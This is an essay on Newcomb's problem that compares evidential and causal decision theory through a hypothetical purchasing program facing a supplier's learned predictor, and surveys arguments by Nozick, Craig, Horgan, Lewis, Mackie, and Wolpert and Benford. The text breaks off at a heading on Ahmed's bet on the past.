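# Newcomb's problem for agents that model their own future choices

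## The two boxes, the two decision rules and the agent that forecasts itself

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything its payoff depends on. The agent may take one or both of two boxes. Before it chooses, a predictor has forecast its choice and used that forecast to decide what to put in one of the boxes. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

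Part of the dispute is over why the forecast and the choice match. The choice may already have been settled when the predictor made its forecast, or the later choice may cause the earlier forecast. Philosophers developed both explanations with gods, aliens and brain measurements in mind. A statistical model trained on the agent's past choices is a much more ordinary predictor, and the agent facing it may also have a model of its own future choices.

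### Nozick's statement of the problem

Nozick's predictor has never made a wrong forecast, and the agent has enormous confidence in its powers. One box holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in the 1969 text. Most later writers make the $1,000 box clear, which makes the problem easier to picture without changing its structure.

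The predictor first examines the agent and forecasts either "one box" or "two boxes". It then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast is "one box" and leaves that box empty if the forecast is "two boxes". The agent chooses only after this, knowing all these rules but not the forecast. Neal adds that the agent needs ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box, because any earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast. Nozick also specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random, say by tossing a coin.

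| | Forecast "one box" | Forecast "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** (opaque box only) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within either column, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. The dominance argument for two-boxing is that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so the agent may as well take the extra $1,000. The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. If the forecast is nearly always right, nearly everyone ends up in the top left or bottom right cell, and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000.

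*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) recounts how Nozick sharpened both arguments. Suppose that everyone who took only the opaque box got the million, while all the "shrewdies" who took both got $1,000. A bystander, or even the next two-boxer, could sensibly bet at high odds that the two-boxer will get only $1,000. But suppose also that the opaque box has a transparent side facing a friend of the agent. The friend can see whether the million is there and, either way, hopes that the agent will take both boxes.

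The puzzle became widely known through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (March 1974), Gardner printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored one-boxing and 37 favored two-boxing. Five proposed to cheat, and the other 17 thought the conditions impossible or the predictor self-contradictory.

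### What each rule computes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected payoff conditional on the act being taken. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the payoff they would cause, holding fixed whatever they do not affect. Both rules weight the same four payoffs by probabilities, but they use different probabilities.

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast is correct given the act, and let it be the same for both acts. EDT weights each payoff by the probability of the forecast given the act:

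V(one box) = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0

V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box.

It would do the same with a far worse predictor. One-boxing comes out ahead when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. This simplifies to 2R − 1 > 1,000/1,000,000, or R > 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two sums. Neal notes that it rises to 0.55 if the prize is only ten times the sure amount. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, although EDT then values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Neal favors two-boxing with predictors of this kind, but he thinks many people would still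 take one box.

CDT weights the payoffs by the plain probability of each forecast, the same for both acts, because the act cannot change a forecast that the predictor has already made. Write q for the agent's probability that the forecast was "one box":

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under causal decision theory (CDT), two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q, the probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000. The predictor's accuracy, R, affects the two values only through q. If the agent gives probability p to its own one-boxing, then q = pR + (1 − p)(1 − R). With R = 0.9 and p = 0.8, q is 0.74, so one-boxing is worth $740,000 and two-boxing is worth $741,000. Changing R or p changes both values by the same amount, so CDT recommends two-boxing at every R.

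CDT and EDT assign the same value to two-boxing when an agent is certain it will two-box. With p = 0 and R = 0.9, q is 0.1, and both rules value two-boxing at $101,000. Both sides accept that two-boxers tend to leave poor. They disagree about what this agent would have got by leaving the $1,000 behind, which is $900,000 according to EDT and $100,000 according to CDT.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two decision rules in the notation of causal statistics. An EDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average payoff among cases in which agents do a. A CDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the average payoff if something outside the system set the act to a without changing the act's causes. Sjölander takes both averages from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

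Nozick used an example to explain why someone might disregard a correlation as strong as the predictor's record. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of an inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would slightly prefer graduate school to professional baseball. Choosing baseball would be evidence that S was not his father, but Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because nothing the man does now alters who his father was. On this view, a statistical link gives no reason to act unless the act influences the state of the world.

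Most people accept the verdict about the baseball player, but it is less clear whether it carries over to the boxes. Nozick conceded in Gardner's column that anyone who offers a parallel case must also explain why the original seems so much harder. One difference is that the content of the box in Newcomb's problem depends on a forecast of the agent's choice, while nobody forecasts anything in the disease story.

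### A purchasing agent and its log

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent, a program that picks among suppliers' offers. One supplier has a log of 10,000 of the program's earlier choices, each recorded with the text of the offer. Many of those offers paired a small sure rebate with a sealed voucher, and the program sometimes took both and sometimes left the rebate. On Monday the supplier trains a model on the log and gives it the text of Tuesday's offer. If the model outputs "one box", the supplier seals a $1,000,000 credit in the voucher. If it outputs "two boxes", the supplier leaves the voucher empty. On Tuesday the program is offered a $1,000 rebate and the sealed voucher, and may take the voucher alone (one box) or both (two boxes). The supplier will never train on Tuesday's choice, and the two will not deal again, so the program has no reputation to protect.

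The program's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps its situation to its act. Here the policy consists of the code, its parameters and any random numbers it draws. The supplier's model is a *learned predictor*, which the supplier fitted to records of this agent's behaviour, possibly without ever seeing the code. The program may also have a *self-model*, its own probabilities for what it will do. These three need not agree. For example, the program's policy might make it certain to take the voucher alone on Tuesday, while the learned predictor gives that act a probability of 90 per cent and the self-model gives it 60. A self-model also creates a difficulty that a passive gambler does not face, because becoming sure of an act can change how good the act looks. A choice that still looks best once the agent is certain of making it is called *ratifiable*.

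Sjölander's causal diagram for Newcomb's problem fits this set-up well. It has arrows from the agent's decision theory to its act and to the forecast, but none from the act to the forecast, because the forecast comes first. In the purchasing case, the policy produced the log, which shaped the learned predictor, which produced Monday's forecast. The same policy then produces Tuesday's act. If the company had installed a different policy a year ago, the log and the forecast might both have been different. Replacing the policy on Monday night, after the supplier has sealed the voucher, does not change the forecast.

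Sjölander uses the diagram to ask which decision theory someone should instil in a whole population of agents. Let Δ be how much instilling CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of the forecast "two boxes". If the agents' models are correct and the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to one-box, the CDT population does better when Δ is below the ratio of the small sum to the large one, which is 0.001 here. EDT recommends one-boxing when 2R − 1 exceeds this same ratio, but 2R − 1 measures how strongly forecasts correlate with acts, whereas Δ measures how much changing the decision theory would change the forecast. If the policy is swapped on Monday night, Δ is zero, however accurate the predictor has been.

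The phrase "90 per cent accurate" is easy to misread. Suppose the program had left the rebate in 99 per cent of its logged choices. A model that always outputs "one box" would then be right 99 per cent of the time. But it would also output "one box" for two-boxers, who would collect $1,001,000, so EDT itself would recommend two-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the general warning that the probability of the act given the forecast can be high while the probability of the forecast given the act is not. The EDT formula uses the second probability. So suppose the supplier tests its model on log entries kept out of training, and finds it right for 90 per cent of the one-boxing entries and 90 per cent of the two-boxing entries. Then R = 0.9 in the sense the formula requires.

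Even then, R is a fact about a run of cases, and the agent has to apply it to itself. Neal explicitly requires that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should shift its probability that the forecast is correct, given its act. His example of a story that breaks this condition is a published vignette in which a philosophy student faces the boxes. The predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty, and then under EDT, too, she should take both. The purchasing agent would be in her position if it had a copy of the supplier's model and could run it on Tuesday's offer. The rules disagree only if the agent cannot do this or has not done it.

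### Two explanations of the match

On the fixed-future reading, the forecast is right because the choice was already settled when the predictor made the forecast. The purchasing agent's code and parameters were in place on Monday, and so was the text of the offer. If those left only one possible act for Tuesday, there was already a fact about Tuesday's choice for the learned predictor to get right. A determinist holds a stronger version, that earlier causes settle the act. Craig, whose predictor is God, holds only that there are already truths about what the agent will freely do, and that God knows them. One-boxers who take this line often add a backtracking counterfactual, a claim that the past would have been different had the present act been different, such as "had I taken both, the forecast would have been 'two boxes'". Two-boxers reply that the dominance argument itself relies on the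 past being settled.

On the backward-causation reading, the choice causes the forecast. Leslie (1991) describes a chain in which two-boxing causes the predictor to have forecast it, and the forecast then causes, in the ordinary forward direction, an empty box. The decision makes the box empty, even though the box was empty before the decision. If the agent knew this, there would be no paradox, since two-boxing would cost it the million and CDT would join EDT in recommending one box. Leslie grants that the idea is very queer, proposes to abandon it, and looks for another account of the predictor's success. A writer in the New Statesman (2025), however, reports a change of mind after conversations with the philosopher Huw Price, on the grounds that quantum mechanics may require backward causation, or at least allow it, and that the paradox would then dissolve. Even if physics allows backward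 causation in general, much more would be needed to show that a purchase on Tuesday caused a model's output on Monday.

In an endnote to his 1969 essay, Nozick said he would not consider backward causation, though he allowed that for some choices it might be the only basis for rejecting the dominance argument. Craig reports that Nozick thought someone who believes the predictor looks into the future has no problem and takes only the opaque box. Neal rules out such a predictor in his statement of the problem, where the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly.

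### What it would take to resolve the problem

An explanation of why the forecast matches the choice has to fit how the forecast is made, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. A being that sees the future and a model trained on a log could both have R = 0.9, but Nozick's remark about looking into the future implies that a two-boxer should treat them differently. Schmidtz and Wright make the choice depend on how much the agent knows about the causal structure. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, and only the opaque one if they could not rule that out. An agent facing Nozick's alien has to guess at that structure. The supplier's log, its training code and the time at which it sealed the voucher can all be inspected, at least in principle, and an explanation that contradicts them is wrong about this predictor.

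The explanation must also give a value to the act the agent does not take. Suppose the purchasing agent is sure to take the voucher alone, with R = 0.9. Both rules then value that act at $900,000. EDT values two-boxing at $101,000 and CDT values it at $901,000, so the recommendation depends only on which of these two figures is right. A record of what the agent does on Tuesday cannot settle that. The problem is harder if the choice was settled on Monday, because Monday's facts then rule out two-boxing on Tuesday, and one has to say which of those facts to give up in imagining it. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes judging an option by how probable a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything the decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. Any reading of Newcomb's problem needs some such rule for what to hold fixed,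 whether it favours one box or two.

Finally, the explanation has to work for a predictor that makes mistakes. Many arguments about Newcomb's problem assume a perfect one, which rules out two of the four outcomes. Craig argues that if God cannot err, there is no possible world in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the million, so the comparison is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. That argument fails at R = 0.9, where one two-boxer in ten finds the million and one one-boxer in ten gets nothing. Neal declines to discuss R = 1 because he cannot see how a participant could be certain of facing a perfect predictor. EDT and CDT already disagree when R is just above 0.5005, and the supplier's model, tested on new entries, was wrong about one in ten.

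## Reading the forecast as a report of a fixed future

Someone who says that the future was fixed all along may mean any of three things. For a purchasing agent that will take the voucher alone on Tuesday, the weakest claim is that this is already true on Monday night. Determinism is the stronger claim that the state of the world on Monday and the laws of nature leave only that act possible. The strongest claim is inevitability, which means that the agent will take the voucher alone whatever it computes on Tuesday.

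A statement about the future can already be true without the event it describes being inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* uses the example of a telephone that will ring at nine tomorrow morning. Suppose it is already true that you will answer it. The caller will get an answer because you pick up the phone, but it does not follow that the caller would get one if you stayed in bed.

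Determinism does not make the act inevitable either. If the program is deterministic, Monday's code and the text of Tuesday's offer determine the act, but they do so through a comparison that the program runs on Tuesday. If that comparison had come out the other way, the program would have taken both. The act would be inevitable if a bug in the module that submits orders made it send "voucher alone" whatever the comparison returned. An engineer could tell the two programs apart by forcing the opposite result into each, because only the buggy one would still send "voucher alone".

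An accurate forecast doesn't show that determinism is true. Suppose that half of the supplier's offers lead the program to leave the rebate with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and that a physically random draw settles each case. A model that can tell the two kinds apart will correctly predict about nine in ten of the one-boxing cases and the same share of the two-boxing cases, even though nothing before Tuesday settled any single choice.

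Some philosophers reject even the claim about truth. In discussing whether there will be a sea battle, Aristotle seems to have held that a statement about an open future event becomes true only when the event occurs. The encyclopedia lists modern defenders of two versions of this view. In one, all such statements are false, and in the other, they are neither true nor false. On either view, Monday's forecast can still turn out right on Tuesday.

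### From a correct forecast to "I cannot do otherwise"

Several writers on Newcomb's problem have concluded that a good enough forecast leaves the agent no choice. Craig quotes Don Locke as saying that a chooser facing an infallible predictor cannot depart from the forecast any more than the predictor can take it back. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit thought that the choice would be an illusion, but that the agent would still have to act as if it were real. The novelist Isaac Asimov, a determinist, said he would take both boxes anyway and give up the million as a futile gesture in support of free will.

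It is a fallacy to infer from an infallible predictor's forecast of "one box" that you necessarily take one box. Necessarily, if the predictor forecast "one box", you take one box. Together with the forecast, this implies that you will take one box, but not that you must. Similarly, whoever wins a race must have entered it, but that doesn't mean anyone forced the winner to enter.

A more careful version adds that the forecast lies in the past, where nobody can change it. The encyclopedia sets this version out for God's beliefs, using the term "now-necessary" for whatever nobody can do anything about any longer. With the boxes in place of the telephone call, the argument runs:

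1. Yesterday the predictor infallibly forecast that you would take one box.
2. If something happened in the past, it is now-necessary that it happened.
3. So it is now-necessary that the predictor forecast "one box".
4. Necessarily, if the predictor forecast "one box", you take one box. (This is what "infallibly" means.)
5. If p is now-necessary, and p necessarily implies q, then q is now-necessary.
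6. So it is now-necessary that you take one box.
7. If that is now-necessary, you cannot do otherwise.
8. So you cannot take both boxes.
9. If you cannot do otherwise, you do not act freely.
10. So you do not take one box freely.

Philosophers generally agree that the encyclopedia's argument, or something close to it, is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Aristotle's view about open events rules out premise 1, because nobody can infallibly believe what is not yet true. Boethius and Aquinas rejected the same premise because they held that God is outside time and so believed nothing *yesterday*. Linda Zagzebski replied that we have no more control over a timeless belief than over a past one. William of Ockham rejected premise 2, holding that God's past beliefs are not in the part of the past that is now-necessary. Few people have rejected premise 5. People who think that one can act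 freely without being able to do otherwise reject premise 9.

Rejecting premise 9 would do little to help the agent. Its choice could still be called free, but step 8 would remain, and if the agent cannot take both boxes, it has no alternative to compare with taking one. Only replies that block the argument before step 8 bear on Newcomb's problem.

For a physical predictor, the argument fails at premise 1. "Infallibly" there means that the predictor could not have made that forecast and been wrong. The supplier's model is wrong about one new entry in ten, so it does not meet this condition, and even a perfect record would not be enough to meet it. Craig makes the same distinction by calling a predictor "inerrant" if it never errs in the actual world and "infallible" only if error is impossible. In the encyclopedia's example of a university calendar, someone can know on strong evidence that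 classes begin on a certain date, and be right, without making it impossible for them to begin later.

A determinist could rebuild the argument by replacing the forecast with the program's code, the text of the offer and the laws of nature, which together do leave only one possible act. But the rebuilt argument does not depend on the forecast or its accuracy, and it would be just as strong if the supplier had never trained a model. It raises a general problem about determinism, which includes the trouble CDT has in valuing an act that the past rules out.

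### Craig on dependence without causation

Craig is defending a God who knows the future, so he can't escape by pointing to errors. He holds that God's past belief depends on what the agent now does, which is in effect to deny premise 2. He takes the core of his case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga:

- If I were to take both boxes, God would have believed that I would take both.
- If I were to take both boxes and God had believed that I would, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.
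- So if I were to take both boxes, God would have put nothing in the opaque box.

A parallel argument shows that if I were to take only the opaque box, God would have put $1,000,000 in it. One-boxing is then the only rational choice.

Several philosophers objected that this makes the choice cause an earlier belief. Craig answers that they have confused causing something with making a statement true. If I take one box on Tuesday, my act makes "he takes one box" true on Tuesday. It also makes "he will take one box" true on Monday, and nobody thinks this involves backward causation. God knows every truth, so on Monday he knows that I will take one box. Had I chosen otherwise, a different sentence would have been true on Monday, and God would have believed that one instead. The sentence's truth depends on the act, not the other way round. Craig concludes that I could choose otherwise, although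 I shall not.

This explains how the truth of a sentence can depend on a later act, but not yet how a belief comes to match that truth. The encyclopedia raises this question about divine foreknowledge generally, and credits Craig with the answer that God's knowledge is simply innate. It adds that sceptics may think this barely answers the question. A God who looked at the future through a sort of time telescope would have a source of information, but that source would probably require backward causation.

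The gap may be tolerable for an omniscient being, whose beliefs match the truth by definition, but not for the supplier's model. The model's output came from the log, the training procedure and the text of the offer. Even if "the program will take the voucher alone on Tuesday" was already true on Monday, its truth played no part in producing that output. Craig himself says that Nozick's original being has no precognition, and that the decision is then "wholly independent" of which state obtains, as it is for the man wondering who his father was. His argument therefore applies only to predictors that have foreknowledge.

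Craig also accepts a strange consequence for an agent who can see into both boxes and sees the million. According to Craig, someone who had resolved to take one box would know that if he took both, the million would prove "hallucinatory or in some way unreal". With an infallible God, something like this must be true, because a two-boxer cannot leave with the million. But with the supplier, an auditor who opened the voucher on Monday night and found the credit could be sure that taking the rebate on Tuesday would not remove it.

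### The payoff table under two counterfactuals

Two-boxers answer with their own counterfactual. Craig reports the philosopher David Lewis's argument that if I left the smaller sum behind, I would be $1,000 poorer than I am going to be with both boxes. Lewis granted one-boxers the conditional "if I take one box, I shall be a millionaire", but it is only about what to expect on learning which act I perform. Lewis thought the choice depends on what would happen if I acted differently, and the contents of the box would then be the same. When asked why two-boxers are not rich, he replied that the riches in this game are reserved for the irrational.

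A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree about what an agent did and received but disagree about what it would have received had it chosen otherwise. The table gives that payoff under two rules. The first holds fixed the contents of the opaque box. The second holds fixed whether the forecast was correct, so a correct forecast would still have been correct.

| What the agent did | Forecast | Payoff | Other act, contents held fixed | Other act, correctness held fixed |
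|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxed | "one box" (right) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxed | "two boxes" (wrong) | $0 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxed | "two boxes" (right) | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxed | "one box" (wrong) | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in every row if the agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. If the agent instead holds fixed whether the forecast is correct, one-boxing is better by $999,000 when the forecast is right and worse by $1,001,000 when it is wrong. Neither act dominates in that case, so the agent has to weight the two rows by their probabilities. At R = 0.9, the average advantage of one-boxing is 0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $799,000, which is also the difference between EDT's values for the two acts, $900,000 and $101,000.

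Craig takes the second rule from John Ferejohn, who proposed drawing the payoff matrix with the columns "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly". Steven Brams thought this the right matrix if the predictor has no control over whether it is correct, and Craig argues that one-boxing is the better choice under either matrix. But the agent has some control over whether the forecast is correct. Once the supplier has forecast "one box" and sealed the voucher, the program makes that forecast right by taking the voucher alone and wrong by taking both. Holding correctness fixed while the act varies therefore means letting Monday's forecast vary with Tuesday's act, which is the point in dispute.

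The two-boxer's rule of holding the past fixed has an awkward result too. Suppose the predictor is in fact always right, and consider the conditionals "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have forecast it" and "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have forecast it". Under the rule, the conditional about the act I don't perform must be false. *Two-boxing is irrational* makes this point against the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper and expresses doubt that English conditionals work that way. A two-boxer can reply that what people would naturally say about an always-correct predictor doesn't affect what is in the box.

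Most writers assume that one-boxing is rational if and only if the backtracking counterfactual is true. John Martin Fischer disputed this, claiming that a two-boxer can accept that the forecast would have been different if the agent had chosen differently and still use the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that Fischer's reasoning is ingenious but fails. If Carlson is right, the two sides have to settle which counterfactual the agent should use.

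### Horgan's argument and the stalemate

Terence Horgan tried to settle Newcomb's problem in favour of one-boxing. His *Essays on paradoxes* (2017) collects three essays on the problem, the second subtitled "A Stalemate". *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post that quotes the essays at length, explains that Horgan started from Lewis's own theory of counterfactuals. Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague, and that people usually resolve the vagueness by keeping the past as it was, as in "if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit". In special contexts they reason backwards, as in "if the match hadn't lit, nobody would have struck it". Lewis denied that Newcomb's problem is such a context, and Horgan claimed that it is.

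To evaluate "if I took both boxes", we ask what happens in the possible world most like ours in which I take both. Lewis looks for a world with the same past, and so with the same contents in the box. Horgan looks first for a world in which the forecast is correct, even if its past differs slightly from ours. His reason is practical. The agent is virtually certain that the predictor got the choice right, and should therefore ignore worlds in which it errs. In the remaining worlds, one-boxers have $1,000,000 and two-boxers have $1,000.

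Ellery Eells objected that this is circular. If I say I'm certain that the forecast is correct *independently* of what I do, I seem to be assuming that it would have been correct whichever act I chose, which is the backtracking counterfactual again. Horgan replied that he meant a different kind of independence. My confidence in the forecast rests on evidence, such as the predictor's record, that doesn't concern which act I will perform. In his third essay he calls this "act-independent knowledge" and uses it to rebuild the case for one-boxing without counterfactuals.

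Eells also offered two-boxers a rule under which the imagined world may differ from ours only in ways that the act itself causes. The forecast could then differ only through backward causation. Horgan replied that Eells was merely stating the two-boxer's preferred reading without giving an independent reason for it, and Craig agrees.

Even so, Horgan came to call the debate a "hopeless stalemate". A two-boxer can refuse to justify her choice without using counterfactuals. She can say that the box either holds the million or does not, that in either case she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and that she needs no other justification. Her reasoning is consistent, but it does not persuade one-boxers, just as Horgan's does not persuade her.

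Horgan shows the same deadlock with two arguments about what is in the agent's power when the predictor is certain to be right. The two-boxer argues that the agent has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000 if the million is in the box, and $1,000 or nothing if it is not, so taking both boxes is better in each case. The one-boxer argues that the agent knows the forecast matches the act and so lacks the power to falsify it. On this view, the agent can get $1,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. Each argument is sound if its notion of power is the relevant one.

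Craig thinks that Horgan conceded too much. Since the dispute is about how to read counterfactuals, Craig finds it reasonable to demand a justification that does not rely on them. He supports this with Horgan's case of a hungry prisoner who is due to die tomorrow and is certain that the forecast is right. The prisoner can see a good meal in one box. If the predictor expected him to leave the meal, the other box contains a note that will free him. Horgan guesses that most two-boxers would "swallow hard" and leave the meal.

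That may well be true, but it does not settle the dispute. A two-boxer will say that a prisoner who eats and dies would have died hungry if he had left the meal, because there was no note. Saying that the principle killed him assumes the one-boxer's counterfactual, that he would have lived if he had left the meal. *Against Newcomb* favors taking the meal and objects that Horgan has only made the correct choice frightening.

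*Against Newcomb* also argues, more interestingly, that nobody can have act-independent knowledge that the forecast matches their act. To know that they match, I must know either both the forecast and my act or a mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses my deliberation, I am not deciding anything, and if it leaves the outcome of my deliberation open, I can't be sure of the match. The post concludes that anyone who believes they face Newcomb's problem should give up that belief.

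The second half of that dilemma is too strong. The supplier tested its model on choices that the program reached by its usual comparison of offers, and the model was right about nine in ten of each kind. This is evidence that the forecasts tend to match the program's choices even when it deliberates. Newcomb's problem needs only an accuracy above 0.5005, not certainty. Whether the program may apply the nine-in-ten figure to its own choice on Tuesday depends on whether it knows anything that sets Tuesday apart from the tested cases, and deliberating doesn't in itself guarantee that it knows such a thing.

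Horgan's argument has a different weakness with this predictor. He sets aside the worlds in which the forecast is wrong as too improbable, but they make up a tenth of the total at R = 0.9 and four tenths at R = 0.6. EDT recommends one-boxing at both values of R without ignoring any world. Using the backtracking counterfactual also requires specifying what would have been different on Monday. If the program would have taken both only because of a different random draw on Tuesday, the log and the forecast would have been the same. If it would have taken both because the company had installed another policy a year earlier, the log would probably have been different, and so would the forecast. The rule "keep the forecast correct" gives the same answer in both cases, even though the facts about the supplier's model imply different ones.

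Horgan ended by calling Newcomb's problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two principles of rationality conflict. He would still take one box. He would regret leaving $1,000 that he could see, but he much prefers that to the regret he would very probably feel if he took both boxes, that of being the sort of person for whom the predictor left the opaque box empty.

### Is it idle to ask what to do?

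The arguments so far rest on the assumption that there is some point in asking which act to choose. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, called the predictor a "seer". Neal reports that Mackie considered the question of what to do "idle" if the player's previous character determines the choice. A seer who can read character then already knows what the player will choose, and advice given at the time of the choice comes too late. Mackie softened this view somewhat for players whose character does not rigidly determine their choice, but the seer will sometimes be wrong about such players.

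Mackie's claim has some force. An engineer who changes the purchasing agent's policy on Monday night is too late to affect the supplier's forecast. But comparing the two acts on Tuesday is still useful, because the comparison is one of the steps by which the program's code produces an act. Without it, the program would buy nothing or fall back on some default. Mackie's conclusion would apply to the program with the bug, which sends "voucher alone" whatever the comparison returns. For the working program, "character determines the choice" and "deliberation determines the choice" describe the same process, the first at the level of the whole policy and the second at the level of a step in it.

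Philosophers disagree about how much difference this step can make. Neal describes Wolfgang Spohn's view that the decision exists before the forecast even if the player has never thought about the question, because thinking about it only reveals a latent opinion. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger and colleagues similarly treat the final choice as the result of a process that began before the forecast. Neal objects that people are "free to reconsider" an opinion and can reach a quite different one. He means "free" in the ordinary sense, which does not require indeterminism.

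A deterministic program can fit both descriptions. Monday's code may already imply that the program will lean towards the rebate at first, find a counterargument and end with the voucher alone. Its final choice was then implicit on Monday, as Spohn would say, even though the program changed its mind on Tuesday, as Neal would say. A predictor that had picked up only the initial leaning would get this choice wrong. So deliberation matters even when the outcome is determined, but it doesn't follow which act the program's deliberation should favour.

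### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Another possible resolution is that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering different questions. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, invent a one-boxer named Fearful and a two-boxer named Realist. Benford, who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no use in fighting a godlike being.

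Fearful and Realist disagree about which probabilities the player controls. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. In Fearful's game the agent sets p and the predictor sets R, the accuracy. The expected payoff is the average of EDT's values for the two acts, weighted by p and 1 − p. With R = 0.9 this comes to $101,000 + p × $799,000, so the agent does best with p = 1 and takes one box. In Realist's game the agent sets p and the predictor sets q, the probability of the forecast "one box", and the two are independent. The expected payoff is now

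q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The agent does best with p = 0, whatever q is, and takes both.

Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose that R = 0.9 and p = 0.5. Then 90 per cent of agents one-box when the forecast is "one box", and only 10 per cent do when it is "two boxes". Realist's choice is supposed to be independent of the forecast, so these shares would have to be equal. With any accuracy above one half, they can be equal only if the agent is certain to perform one of the acts, in which case one group of cases may be empty, or the agent performs the same act in both. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox comes from treating two games as one, when each has a clear answer.

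This analysis does not depend on a fixed future. The paper uses determinism only as a reason to suppose that a perfect forecasting algorithm exists, and Wolpert and Benford call perfect accuracy a "red herring", because the games conflict at lower accuracies too. They say the same about "free will" and "causality", which they consider too vague or controversial to be needed. The order of events does not matter either. The longer version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), also notes that the formulas contain no times, so the "forecast" could come after the choice, and the predictor could even watch the choice being made.

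Neal replies that Realist's game is not Newcomb's problem, because a predictor whose forecast is statistically independent of the act has no skill. The predictor's skill is the defining feature of the problem. Two-boxers do not need to assume independence. They can accept that R = 0.9 and that forecasts correlate with acts, and deny only that the act influences the forecast. Neal quotes Lewis, who insists that an act's utility must be defined with unconditional probabilities, as in CDT. So EDT and CDT disagree about the same game, and Wolpert and Benford have not dissolved the disagreement.

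The reply is right. Wolpert and Benford's two games have only two variables, the act and the forecast. The supplier's case adds a third, the policy that influences both, so the forecast can correlate with the act without either one influencing the other.

Reversing the order of events, as they do, reveals the same omission. If the supplier fills the voucher on Wednesday, after the program has committed itself, it could use Monday's model and ignore the purchase, or it could read the receipt with a scanner that misreads one in ten. Both methods can be right nine times in ten about each act, so the probabilities of act and "forecast" can be the same. But CDT recommends one-boxing with the scanner, because taking the rebate makes an empty voucher more likely, and two-boxing with Monday's model, because taking the rebate doesn't affect the voucher. Nozick noticed in 1969 that the predictor could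 put the money in place after the choice without weakening the case for two-boxing. He suggested that the crucial fact is whether the act influences the contents, and that it matters much less whether they are already fixed.

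## Comparing two acts when the past already determines one of them

Suppose the purchasing agent is a deterministic program that will take only the voucher on Tuesday. To evaluate taking both, we have to imagine a different past, different laws, or one small event that breaks the laws. Schwarz (2014) argues in *Decision-making under determinism* that CDT ought to hold the distant past and the laws fixed, because the program has no causal influence over either. But together they logically imply what the program will do, which CDT has to vary to compare the two acts.

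Under determinism, Lewis's rule of keeping the past as it was requires a small violation of the laws. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, illustrates this with Richard Nixon's washing machine. Nixon does not press the button, and we ask whether his clothes would have been ready an hour later if he had. Lewis considers possible worlds that match ours exactly until shortly before Nixon's choice. Then an event breaks our laws, perhaps the firing of one extra neuron in Nixon's brain, which Lewis called a "small miracle". Nixon presses the button, and everything afterwards follows our laws. If his clothes are ready in all of these worlds, the answer is yes. If Nixon does in fact press the button, the closest world where he presses it is our own, which contains no miracle.

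The miracle is harmless in Newcomb's problem because nobody's payoff depends on whether our laws of nature hold. If the program had taken both boxes, the first difference from what actually happened might have been a single flipped bit on Tuesday, which would violate those laws. Ahmed constructed two choices in which the payoff does depend on such facts.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

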